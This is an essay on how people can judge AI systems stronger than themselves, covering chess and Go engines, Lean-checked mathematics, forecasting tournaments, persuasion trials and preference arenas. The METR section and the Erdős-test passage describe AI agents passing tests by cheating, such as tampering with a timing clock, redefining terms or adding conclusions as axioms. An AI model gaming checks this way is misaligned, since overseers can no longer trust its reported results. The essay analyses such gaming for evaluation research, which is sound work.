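If Deep Blue plays the move that the observer thought only 10% likely, the observer should therefore conclude that the move is good and that the game is going worse than it seemed, but if RandomBlue plays it, the move is probably a mistake. This reasoning can't establish that Deep Blue is competent, because the observer must already believe that to use it. Deep Blue's strange rook move in 1997 came from a bug, and if Nate Silver is right about how Kasparov took it, Kasparov treated what was in effect a random move as one chosen for its strength.

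Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a program can be unpredictable but worse than people overall, if it explores possibilities they rarely consider. For example, the opponent trained to beat KataGo plays strangely and loses to ordinary amateurs. By contrast, a perfect tic-tac-toe player never surprises anyone who knows the game well.

### Measuring optimisation

Yudkowsky also proposed a measure of how small a target a system has hit. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, another essay from 2008, he ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and counts those at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power, in bits, is

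OP = −log2(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all outcomes).

If some outcomes are more likely than others when nobody is trying to cause any of them, we use their probabilities instead of counting them. In a match of ten games without draws, where each game would otherwise be a coin toss, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of results.

| Program's result | Sequences at least as good | Optimisation power |
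|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9–1 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 5–5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 0–10 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

The calculation requires a known ranking of outcomes. If the program had been trying to lose, 10–0 would score 0 bits and 0–10 would score 10. Someone who chooses the ranking after seeing the result can make any result look impressive. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so a ranking that puts the observed sequence first would give it a score of 30 bits.

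As a safeguard, Yudkowsky requires that a statement of a system's goal and capability shorten the description of everything one observes by more than the statement's own length. "It plays to win at chess" is a short statement that helps predict thousands of results. A goal invented to fit thirty coin tosses takes as long to state as the sequence itself and does not help predict the next thirty.

We can sometimes recognise skill without knowing the exact ranking. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that someone had designed it well, without knowing its final purpose, because many purposes require moving electricity efficiently. But the explorers still assume that the builders wanted efficiency, which is a partial ranking.

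One reader compared the measure to a common misuse of p-values. The measure uses the chance of doing at least this well without optimisation, but ignores how likely the actual result would be with optimisation. Suppose someone claims that Stockfish secretly played for one side in a match between novices, and that side won 9–1. If the players were equal, that side would have only about a 1% chance of doing at least that well. But Stockfish would almost never lose to a novice, so the one loss is strong evidence against the claim.

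The measure also cannot distinguish between programs that always win. If each game is treated as a coin toss, AlphaGo Master's 60–0 score is worth 60 bits, and any other program that won all sixty would get the same number, however much stronger it was. More games would not separate them if both kept winning, because each total would grow by one bit per game. As with ratings, the remedy is to give the programs stronger opponents or a handicap until they sometimes lose.

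### The intentional stance

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain when it makes sense to describe a machine in terms of goals. An opponent could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which would take far too long, or from the design of its program, if they knew the program well enough. They could also assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and work out which move would be reasonable. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. Using it is a practical decision and doesn't require the computer to have a mind like a person's.

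Someone using the intentional stance can predict a single move only if they can work out which move is good. This works well when there is an obvious recapture or a checkmate in one. For most moves of a superhuman program, they can make only Yudkowsky's kind of prediction, that the program will win.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky adds that the stance is worth using only if no simpler description does as well. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Talking about goals becomes useful when people can disturb a system in ways that make its next steps hard to predict, but can still predict a narrow range of final outcomes. Its usefulness depends on the observer as well as the system, because a being that could calculate everything in a player's brain would not need to mention what the player wants.

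### Whether an observer can name a better move

Efficiency relative to an observer makes this dependence precise. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls a system instrumentally efficient relative to you if its choices always serve its goals at least as well as the best alternative you can think of. In practice, you cannot reliably name a better move. The system may still make many mistakes, as long as you can't identify them in advance.

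Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts chess engines from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur might notice that the older engine moved its queen more often than winning required. Without computer help, the same amateur could find no such habit in the newer engine, and could explain any of its moves only as likely to lead to a win. Arbital doesn't claim this for a grandmaster with hours to think, and says that even modern engines are not so strong that every apparent mistake must be a good move.

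Efficiency relative to a particular person is a weaker standard than optimal play and much easier to test. When that person thinks the engine has made a mistake, they suggest an alternative, and testers play out both moves many times against strong opposition. If the person's moves do no better on average over many challenges, the engine is efficient relative to them, at least in the positions tested.

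A commenter on Arbital's article claims that a program that isn't efficient at chess can't play superhuman chess. The same claim about Go is false if "superhuman" refers to average strength. An amateur who knows the ring attack can find the move that saves a threatened group, while KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the group. KataGo is far better than that amateur in normal positions, but it is inefficient relative to the amateur in positions like this.

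Efficiency also doesn't show that a system is pursuing anything. Share prices can be efficient in a related sense, because hardly anyone can reliably say which way they are wrong. But a market doesn't choose its prices to reach some outcome. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* says the claim was that good enough optimisers are efficient, not that every efficient system is an optimiser.

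### AlphaGo's lost points

Efficiency is relative to the system's own goals, so an observer who assumes the wrong goal will see mistakes that aren't there. This happened with AlphaGo, which often gave up points near the end of games it was winning. In May 2017 it won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin, although commentators thought it had been comfortably ahead.

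AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning and took no account of the margin. Suppose it has a choice between two moves.

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins | Margin if it loses | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | +15 | −10 | +13.8 |
| B | 99% | +3 | −10 | +2.9 |

Choosing move B over move A gives up nearly 11 points to cut the risk of losing from 5% to 1%. B is therefore the better choice for a player whose only aim is to win, but an observer who assumes that AlphaGo maximises points will record it as a mistake.

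The same confusion helps explain why Go programs seem to make so many late errors when researchers count every move, including those played after the game is decided.

Trading points for safety, as with move B, probably explains only some of the points AlphaGo lost, although it is the usual explanation. When a program gives ten moves a 99.5% chance of winning, the real differences between them may be smaller than the errors in its estimates. The estimates then give it no basis for choosing the move that keeps the most points, so it may give up a point without making the win any safer. This does no harm if the game really is won. But KataGo's estimates are just as high shortly before it loses to the ring attack, and a program that has misjudged the game that badly may need the points it gave up.

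An observer could excuse any bad move by inventing a goal that it serves. The claim that AlphaGo plays only to win avoids this problem because it can be tested against other moves. If the claim is right, AlphaGo should give up points when far ahead but not in close games, and it should take wild risks when far behind, since losing by thirty points is no worse than losing by one. Some of its poor moves after Lee Sedol's wedge may have been such risks, though its first reply was an error.

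### Where the goal is in the program

DeepMind's researchers chose AlphaGo's objective, so they didn't have to infer it from its games. Arbital makes the same point about Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't predict its moves but knew that it would select them for their chances of winning. In such programs, one can identify the number that estimates the chance of winning and the search for moves that raise it. Reversing the sign of that number throughout the program would make it search for losing moves instead.

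Even in these programs, some parts are more directed at the goal than others. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela in three forms. The first plays the move that the policy network ranks highest. The second uses only the value network, which estimates the chance of winning. The third combines both networks with a search of 400 simulations.

| | Policy only | Value only | Both, with search |
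|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tournament rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, tournament rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

In both programs, choosing moves by the estimated chance of winning worked better than following the policy network. Adding search then raised the ratings by much more, but made less difference to the share of puzzles solved.

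The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations does not search, but it explicitly estimates the chance of winning by predicting the win percentage Stockfish would give each move. One of the smaller networks they trained to compare methods learned only to predict Stockfish's choice of move. Its training included no explicit information about winning, yet it solved 65.7% of the puzzles. A network of the same size that predicted win percentages solved 83.3%, but it had learned from far more data, which seems to explain most of the difference.

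So a network can play fairly well without an explicit estimate of its chances. It may still have learned to keep track of who is winning, since that would help it predict Stockfish's moves, but its own moves don't show whether it has.

Dennett often quoted a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful for beating the program, but the code contained no such rule. The habit was a side effect of other rules. The same may be true of larger goals. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* gives biological evolution as an example of powerful optimisation whose target isn't written down anywhere.

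An explicit estimate doesn't guarantee that a program will pursue the goal well, either. In one game, a smaller version of the network that predicts winning percentages could have forced checkmate in three moves, but chose a line that took five. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so nothing favoured the shorter one. Because the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it may switch to a different winning plan on the next turn, and it sometimes fails to finish a won game and draws or even loses. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when all five had predicted winning percentages above 99%. AlphaGo didn't distinguish between ways of winning either, but this matters less in Go, where the board fills up and the game ends anyway.

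### Correct moves that Leela's network discards

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines how one of Leela's networks arrives at a move. The network processes a position in 15 successive layers and normally chooses a move only from the output of the last. Sandmann and colleagues passed the output of each layer to the part of the network that selects moves, which shows what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer.

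In many puzzles, an earlier layer of the network produced the right move but the final output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and compared them with 23,601 similar ones that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten ones end in checkmate. The network usually rejected a sacrifice or another forcing move, and in 68.3% of cases it played a quiet move instead.

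Earlier research had found that the network represents future moves of the winning line internally and uses them to choose its first move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs, so the network hadn't simply failed to look ahead. They also found that its last layers shift towards safer play. When they altered the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

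In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it had chosen. These estimates came from showing the network the position after each move, which amounts to a search one move deep. The network didn't have them when it chose, so it wasn't ignoring them.

The policy network wasn't trained to make these mistakes. It learns to match the moves that Leela's search examines most, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent 93.1% of its effort on the correct move on average. They suggest that caution is sensible in ordinary games and that the network also applies it in rare positions where caution is wrong. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. They made the internal changes in only one network, defined safety with an old version of Stockfish's handwritten rules, and don't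 know exactly how the network implements its caution.

### What results can decide

Game results can settle some questions about objectives. If two possible goals favour different moves in some positions, researchers can collect those positions and see which moves the program plays, as with AlphaGo's endgames. Interfering with the game tests whether a program keeps finding a way to win or only follows a familiar sequence of moves.

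Game results can't show whether a program represents its goal. A table listing Stockfish's move in every possible position would win exactly the same games as Stockfish without estimating anything, though nobody could build one. Real imitators are never perfect copies, so unusual positions may reveal a difference. But a wrong move in such a position could also come from a program with a clear objective and a poor estimate.

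To distinguish these cases, someone has to change the program or look inside it. Reversing the evaluation would make a searching engine play to lose at once, while a network that only predicts Stockfish's moves has no evaluation to reverse. An observer could have noticed from Leela's moves that its policy network misses sacrifices, since 57% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set involve one, compared with 26% of those it solved. But the moves could not have shown whether the network never found the sacrifice or found it and then discarded it, because it would have played the same quiet moves either way.

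## Judging superhuman AI by results the judge does not decide

A game's result can't reveal what goes on inside a program, but it can show that the program plays better than the people judging it. This works because games have five useful features:

1. The rules decide who won, whatever anyone thinks of the play.
2. The judge doesn't need to play well. A beginner who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate that surprised a grandmaster.
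3. Another game is cheap, so testers can play enough of them to rule out luck.
4. There are strong opponents, human or machine.
5. Everyone knows the goal, and the rules reward exactly that.

Some other activities share enough of these features to allow a similar test.

| Activity | What decides the result | What another trial takes | What the AI is up against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a proof checker | up to a few hundred dollars of computing | problems that people have failed to solve |
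| Forecasting | later events | weeks or months of waiting | other entrants in a tournament |
| Persuasion | what listeners say or do | new listeners | debaters and canvassers |
| Long software tasks | mostly automated tests | hours or days of computing | the time skilled people need |

The fifth feature causes the most trouble outside games, because a result can reward something slightly different from what people want.

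### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which takes expertise and a lot of time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges this problem in describing the company's attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test for AI. In a second round of the same project, thirty referees graded 39 proofs from four AI systems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Referees would have to repeat this work for every new system.

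A proof checker verifies proofs without the need for referees. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. This check is as mechanical as confirming a checkmate, however hard the proof was to find.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came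 with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that figure depends more on how many papers people had found time to read than on how many are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to have errors, possibly serious ones.

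If each family answers one of the problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures too. Without them, nobody can test another system on the same problems or see which kinds of problem this one fails to solve. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, the mathematician Terence Tao complained more generally that "successes are announced and failures are not."

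### What a passed check establishes

Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms. It doesn't confirm that a proof written in ordinary language is right, even if someone has presented the Lean code as a translation of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and returned a Lean proof that passed. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the submitted proof is still wrong.

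The same kind of mismatch occurs in a proof OpenAI announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point the written paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a somewhat different argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

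The Lean proof is enough for someone asking whether an AI system can prove difficult theorems. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper or use one of its intermediate results, and they still have to check the paper line by line.

People also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. An earlier AI system worked on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Density can be defined in several ways, and Lean can't determine which one Erdős meant. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the problem remains open under a third.

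Outsiders can't judge a claimed proof without seeing it. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists. Proving this is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so until the committee releases it, anyone who believes the claim is trusting OpenAI.

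### Open problems as opponents

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, designed a test that avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each of which he judged important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He also checked the formal statements that AI had written for 18 of them. People therefore make their judgements before any system attempts a conjecture, and the checker then assesses the attempts.

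Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A system could cheat by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. To prevent this, the checker compares the statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof from scratch.

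| Test | Conjectures resolved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard budget | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, standard budget | 0 each |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts including larger budgets | 5 |

Even this test needed a decision about scoring. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch measured the cost using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts had actually cost around $550 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed one solution because it had cost $405. Readers who disagree with that choice can see exactly what it changed.

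The excluded solution settled a question that Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. He wanted the largest number in the set to be as small as possible. The powers of two work, since the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have 16 different sums, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number cannot fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The fraction is 0.5 for the powers of two and about 0.44 for {3, 5, 6, 7}, and mathematicians had reduced it to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

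Mathematicians had worked on that problem for decades, so solving it is better evidence of unusual ability than a high exam mark. The comparison with people is less direct than in a match against a champion, though, because nobody knows how many hours people had spent on each problem or how they would do with a comparable budget and modern tools. The results also vary with the budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts, and solving all five took over $220,000 of computing. It solved none of the 56 other conjectures it tried, in 172 attempts.

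The number of solved problems soon rose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of results, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people or AI by 29 October. Many of the solutions come from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. These don't count towards any model's score because OpenAI worked under different conditions, but they show how quickly a statement about what AI can't prove goes out of date.

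A low score may understate a system's ability, because finding an argument and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mostly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

A theorem with a checked proof stays true no matter who challenges it, whereas beating one opponent is weak evidence of how a program will do against a different one, as KataGo's defeats showed. But a correct proof doesn't show how close the system comes to the best possible mathematician, who might quickly settle the remaining 51 conjectures or find that some of them can't be settled from Lean's axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and that finding the right question is often the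 harder part of research.

Lean also does not check where an idea came from. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Those two results can be correct and still be weaker evidence of originality than they first seemed.

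### Forecasting

A person doesn't need to be a good forecaster to judge forecasts, because they can be compared with what happened. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters answer the same two questions, and the first event happens but the second doesn't.

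| | First event (happened) | Second event (didn't) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's forecasts | 80% | 30% | |
| Anna's scores | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Ben's forecasts | 95% | 60% | |
| Ben's scores | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.181 |

Ben did better on the first question but paid heavily for the second. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

If an event's real probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

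p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The second part is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The first part remains even for a perfect forecaster. Anna's score of 0.065 in the example is the same whatever the real probabilities were. If they were 80% and 30%, her forecasts were perfect, and she beat the best expected score of 0.185 by luck. If they were 99% and 1%, her forecasts were far too cautious, and the best expected score was about 0.01.

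Forecasting therefore resembles chess. Nobody knows the best achievable score, but comparing forecasters' scores can still show who is better, because the unavoidable part of the score is the same for everyone who answers the same questions and cancels out.

It takes many questions, however. Suppose events have a real probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's advantage averages only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes around 320 questions for a 95% confidence interval around that average to exclude zero. That assumes the questions are independent, but real ones often aren't, since a single war can affect dozens of them.

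Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting platform, announced in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI would overtake its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been aboard a particular ship. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* explains that the contest scored entrants on how close their forecasts came to what happened.

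Finishing places don't show how far apart the scores were, and the best of several hundred entrants is bound to have had some luck. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the next one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes such tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head competition. It also mentions better evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. A real difference can go undetected when there are too few questions, so this finding doesn't prove equality, but it is consistent with the Cup results. Together they support the claim that the best AI forecasters are about as good as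 the best people, but they don't yet show that AI reliably beats them.

Developers can test a system without waiting for results if they give it only the information available at some past date and ask questions whose answers are now known. They can repeat this test easily, but only with machines, because people can't forget what has happened since. But a model may have learned the answer in training, or may find it in a document that someone updated after that date. Metaculus uses questions about the future partly because their answers don't exist yet and so can't leak. Contradictory forecasts can also reveal an error before the event, though they don't show who is the better forecaster.

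Some forecasters point to their profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Kalshi pays according to what happens, so the result is objective, but it also depends on how wrong the other traders were and how much the developer risked. It is also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about such returns because they are extreme.

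The method works less well for the questions that governments and companies care about most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how cutting police funding would affect crime. If a city makes the cut, we can observe how much crime follows, but not how much there would have been without the cut. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI was much weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought that AI had since improved but was still behind the top human forecasters. An AI's good record on oil prices and elections is therefore only partial evidence that its policy advice is good.

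### Persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion without a judge who can recognise a good argument. They randomly assign listeners to talk with an AI system or a human expert, then measure how much the listeners' opinions changed or how much money they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

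The opponents were strong, since canvassers ask for donations for a living and debate champions have beaten other good debaters. Donations are also better evidence than stated opinions, because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds just to be polite, while donating means giving up money. Without random assignment, the AI might have done better only because it talked to more generous people.

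These results don't show that the AI was right. Debaters often have to argue for whichever side they draw. If a system can move people ten points towards either answer to a yes-or-no question, and a coin decides which side it argues, it will move them away from the truth half the time. Its persuasion score would be the same whether or not it knew the correct answer. People can therefore agree on the result of a persuasion test and still disagree about whether a high score is good.

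Researchers also can't say how close the AI came to the limit, because nobody knows how much the best possible persuader could achieve with the same listeners. The AI's margin over humans may not last, because listeners can learn to distrust a technique once they recognise it, much as Go players learned how to beat KataGo. Repeating the trial on listeners with more experience of persuasive AI could produce a different result.

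### When cheating passes the test

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how well they carry out long tasks, mainly in software. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It usually succeeds on much shorter tasks and fails on much longer ones.

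In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust, and had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A made-up example with far fewer tasks shows how this can happen.

| Time a person needs | Tasks | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Failed |
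|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The same behaviour gives the system a horizon of 8 hours if cheating counts as failure and 32 hours if it counts as success, because the horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The difference can be even larger on real data, because METR estimates the horizon from the point where a curve of success rate against task length crosses 50%. When success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate moves that point a long way.

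Cheating is possible because an automated test only approximates what people want. A programmer who wants a faster program might write a test that measures its running time, which an AI system could pass by speeding up the program or by tampering with the clock. Chess has no gap between the test and the goal, because checkmate is the goal. Mathematics comes close to this when people have written the right statement in Lean, and the precautions in the Erdős test preserve this.

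Before cheats can be disqualified, somebody has to find them. That can mean reading long records of what the system did and deciding whether an odd shortcut broke the rules or was just clever. Whoever reads them may need to understand the task almost as well as the system does. The test then no longer has the advantage of needing only a judge without special skill, and this happens on the longest tasks, where people most want to know what the system can do.

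The low estimate, which counts every cheat as a failure, could understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. The best way to narrow the range is to close the loophole and run the same tasks again, as Wang and colleagues did after their first opponent beat KataGo through a quirk in how the game ends.

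### Language models playing games

Since August 2025, some developers have gone back to games to compare general language models. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google company that hosts data-science competitions, set up Game Arena, where models play against each other. They argued that games have a clear winner and get harder as the opponents improve. Fixed sets of questions become less useful over time, because models may have seen the answers in training and scores near 100% no longer separate the best systems.

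Games meet every condition on the list, but ranking language models at chess only compares their chess within a small pool. OpenAI's o3 won Kaggle's first chess exhibition, in 2025. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that the models in that event often blundered or tried to make illegal moves. In 2026 they knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words, while ordinary chess engines had been superhuman for about two decades. A model can therefore win such an event while playing far below the level of the best humans.

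Skill at chess is also a poor guide to a language model's other abilities. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is far behind current systems at most tasks, plays at an estimated rating of around 1700 just by predicting the next move. Training on chess matters more than general ability. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on chess data, and it did better on several chess tests than an OpenAI model with about 120 billion. If developers start training their models for the games in the arena, the ranking may mainly show which developers trained hardest for them. New games that nobody has prepared for would be a better test, but they would lack the strong human players who make a chess result easy to interpret.

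## Judging superhuman AI when a person or a model decides who did better

Much of the work people give to AI systems has no checkmate or proof checker to settle who did better, so a person or a model has to read two answers and choose. Ratings computed from these choices are less reliable than chess ratings, even though they use the same formula, because the result depends on the judge. Two judges may disagree about which medical answer is better, whereas a beginner and a grandmaster would record the same result for a game of chess. Collecting more votes won't remove a mistake that most judges make.

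### How a preference arena works

In a preference arena, a visitor types a question and gets answers from two anonymous language models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie before learning which models wrote them. The best-known arena, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023. The French government runs a similar one called Compar:IA.

The arena then fits ratings to all the votes at once, using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Elo formula in another form. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to any question. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss. It then adds a constant to every rating so that a chosen reference model scores 1,114. A 100-point lead means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model about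 64% of the time.

Like any rating, an arena rating only compares members of the same pool, and this pool contains no people. So even with perfect voters, an arena couldn't show that its top model is superhuman. It could do so only if human experts also submitted anonymous answers and voters could recognise the better answer when an expert and a model disagreed.

The usual margins of error also assume that votes are independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Chatbot Arena's data doesn't identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes.

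### Style and substance

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA. They added measures of each answer's style to the rating formula to see which features were associated with winning, after accounting for which model wrote the answer. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning (about 30 rating points) when they included only formatting, and 11% higher odds (about 18 points) when they also included length and language. Varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds.

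Adjusting for style can greatly change the ranking. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th by raw votes and 1st after the site adjusted for length and formatting. Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th.

Adjusting a ranking for formatting could remove real differences in ability, because good writers may use headings and bold text to make an answer clearer. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.72 for raw votes and 0.70 after the adjustment. The adjustment changes what the ranking measures, but there is no evidence that it brings the ranking closer to ability.

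Irrelevant citations are a clearer case of voters rewarding something worthless. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compares models that search the web, voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported the claim next to them (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the rating model). *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that its voters did prefer correctly attributed citations, and that they favoured long answers less than voters elsewhere. The size of these biases therefore seems to depend on who votes and what they ask.

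The best way to separate style from content is to change the style deliberately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) instructed models to sound more or less assertive, and found that annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors and contradictions in assertive answers. The separation wasn't perfect, because models told to be less assertive also refused to answer more often. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of fluent, well-organised answers tended to fill in gaps and explain away contradictions. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer, so a lack of expertise doesn't fully explain this failure.

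### How the less accurate system can come first

Suppose Careful answers 80% of questions correctly and writes cautiously, while Bold answers 70% correctly and always sounds sure. Their errors are independent. A judge notices 60% of Careful's errors but only 20% of Bold's. If the judge notices an error in only one of the two answers, the judge votes against that answer.

The judge notices an error in 12% of Careful's answers (60% of 20%) and in 6% of Bold's (20% of 30%). Careful wins outright when the judge notices an error only in Bold's answer, which happens in 0.06 × 0.88, or 5.3%, of comparisons. Bold wins outright in 0.12 × 0.94, or 11.3%. In the remaining 83.4%, the judge sees no difference in accuracy and has to choose for some other reason.

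| Judge | Votes for Careful | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| Notices every error, otherwise tosses a coin | 55% | Careful by 35 |
| Misses more of Bold's errors, otherwise tosses a coin | 47% | Bold by 21 |
| Misses more of Bold's errors, otherwise picks Bold 60% of the time | 39% | Bold by 80 |

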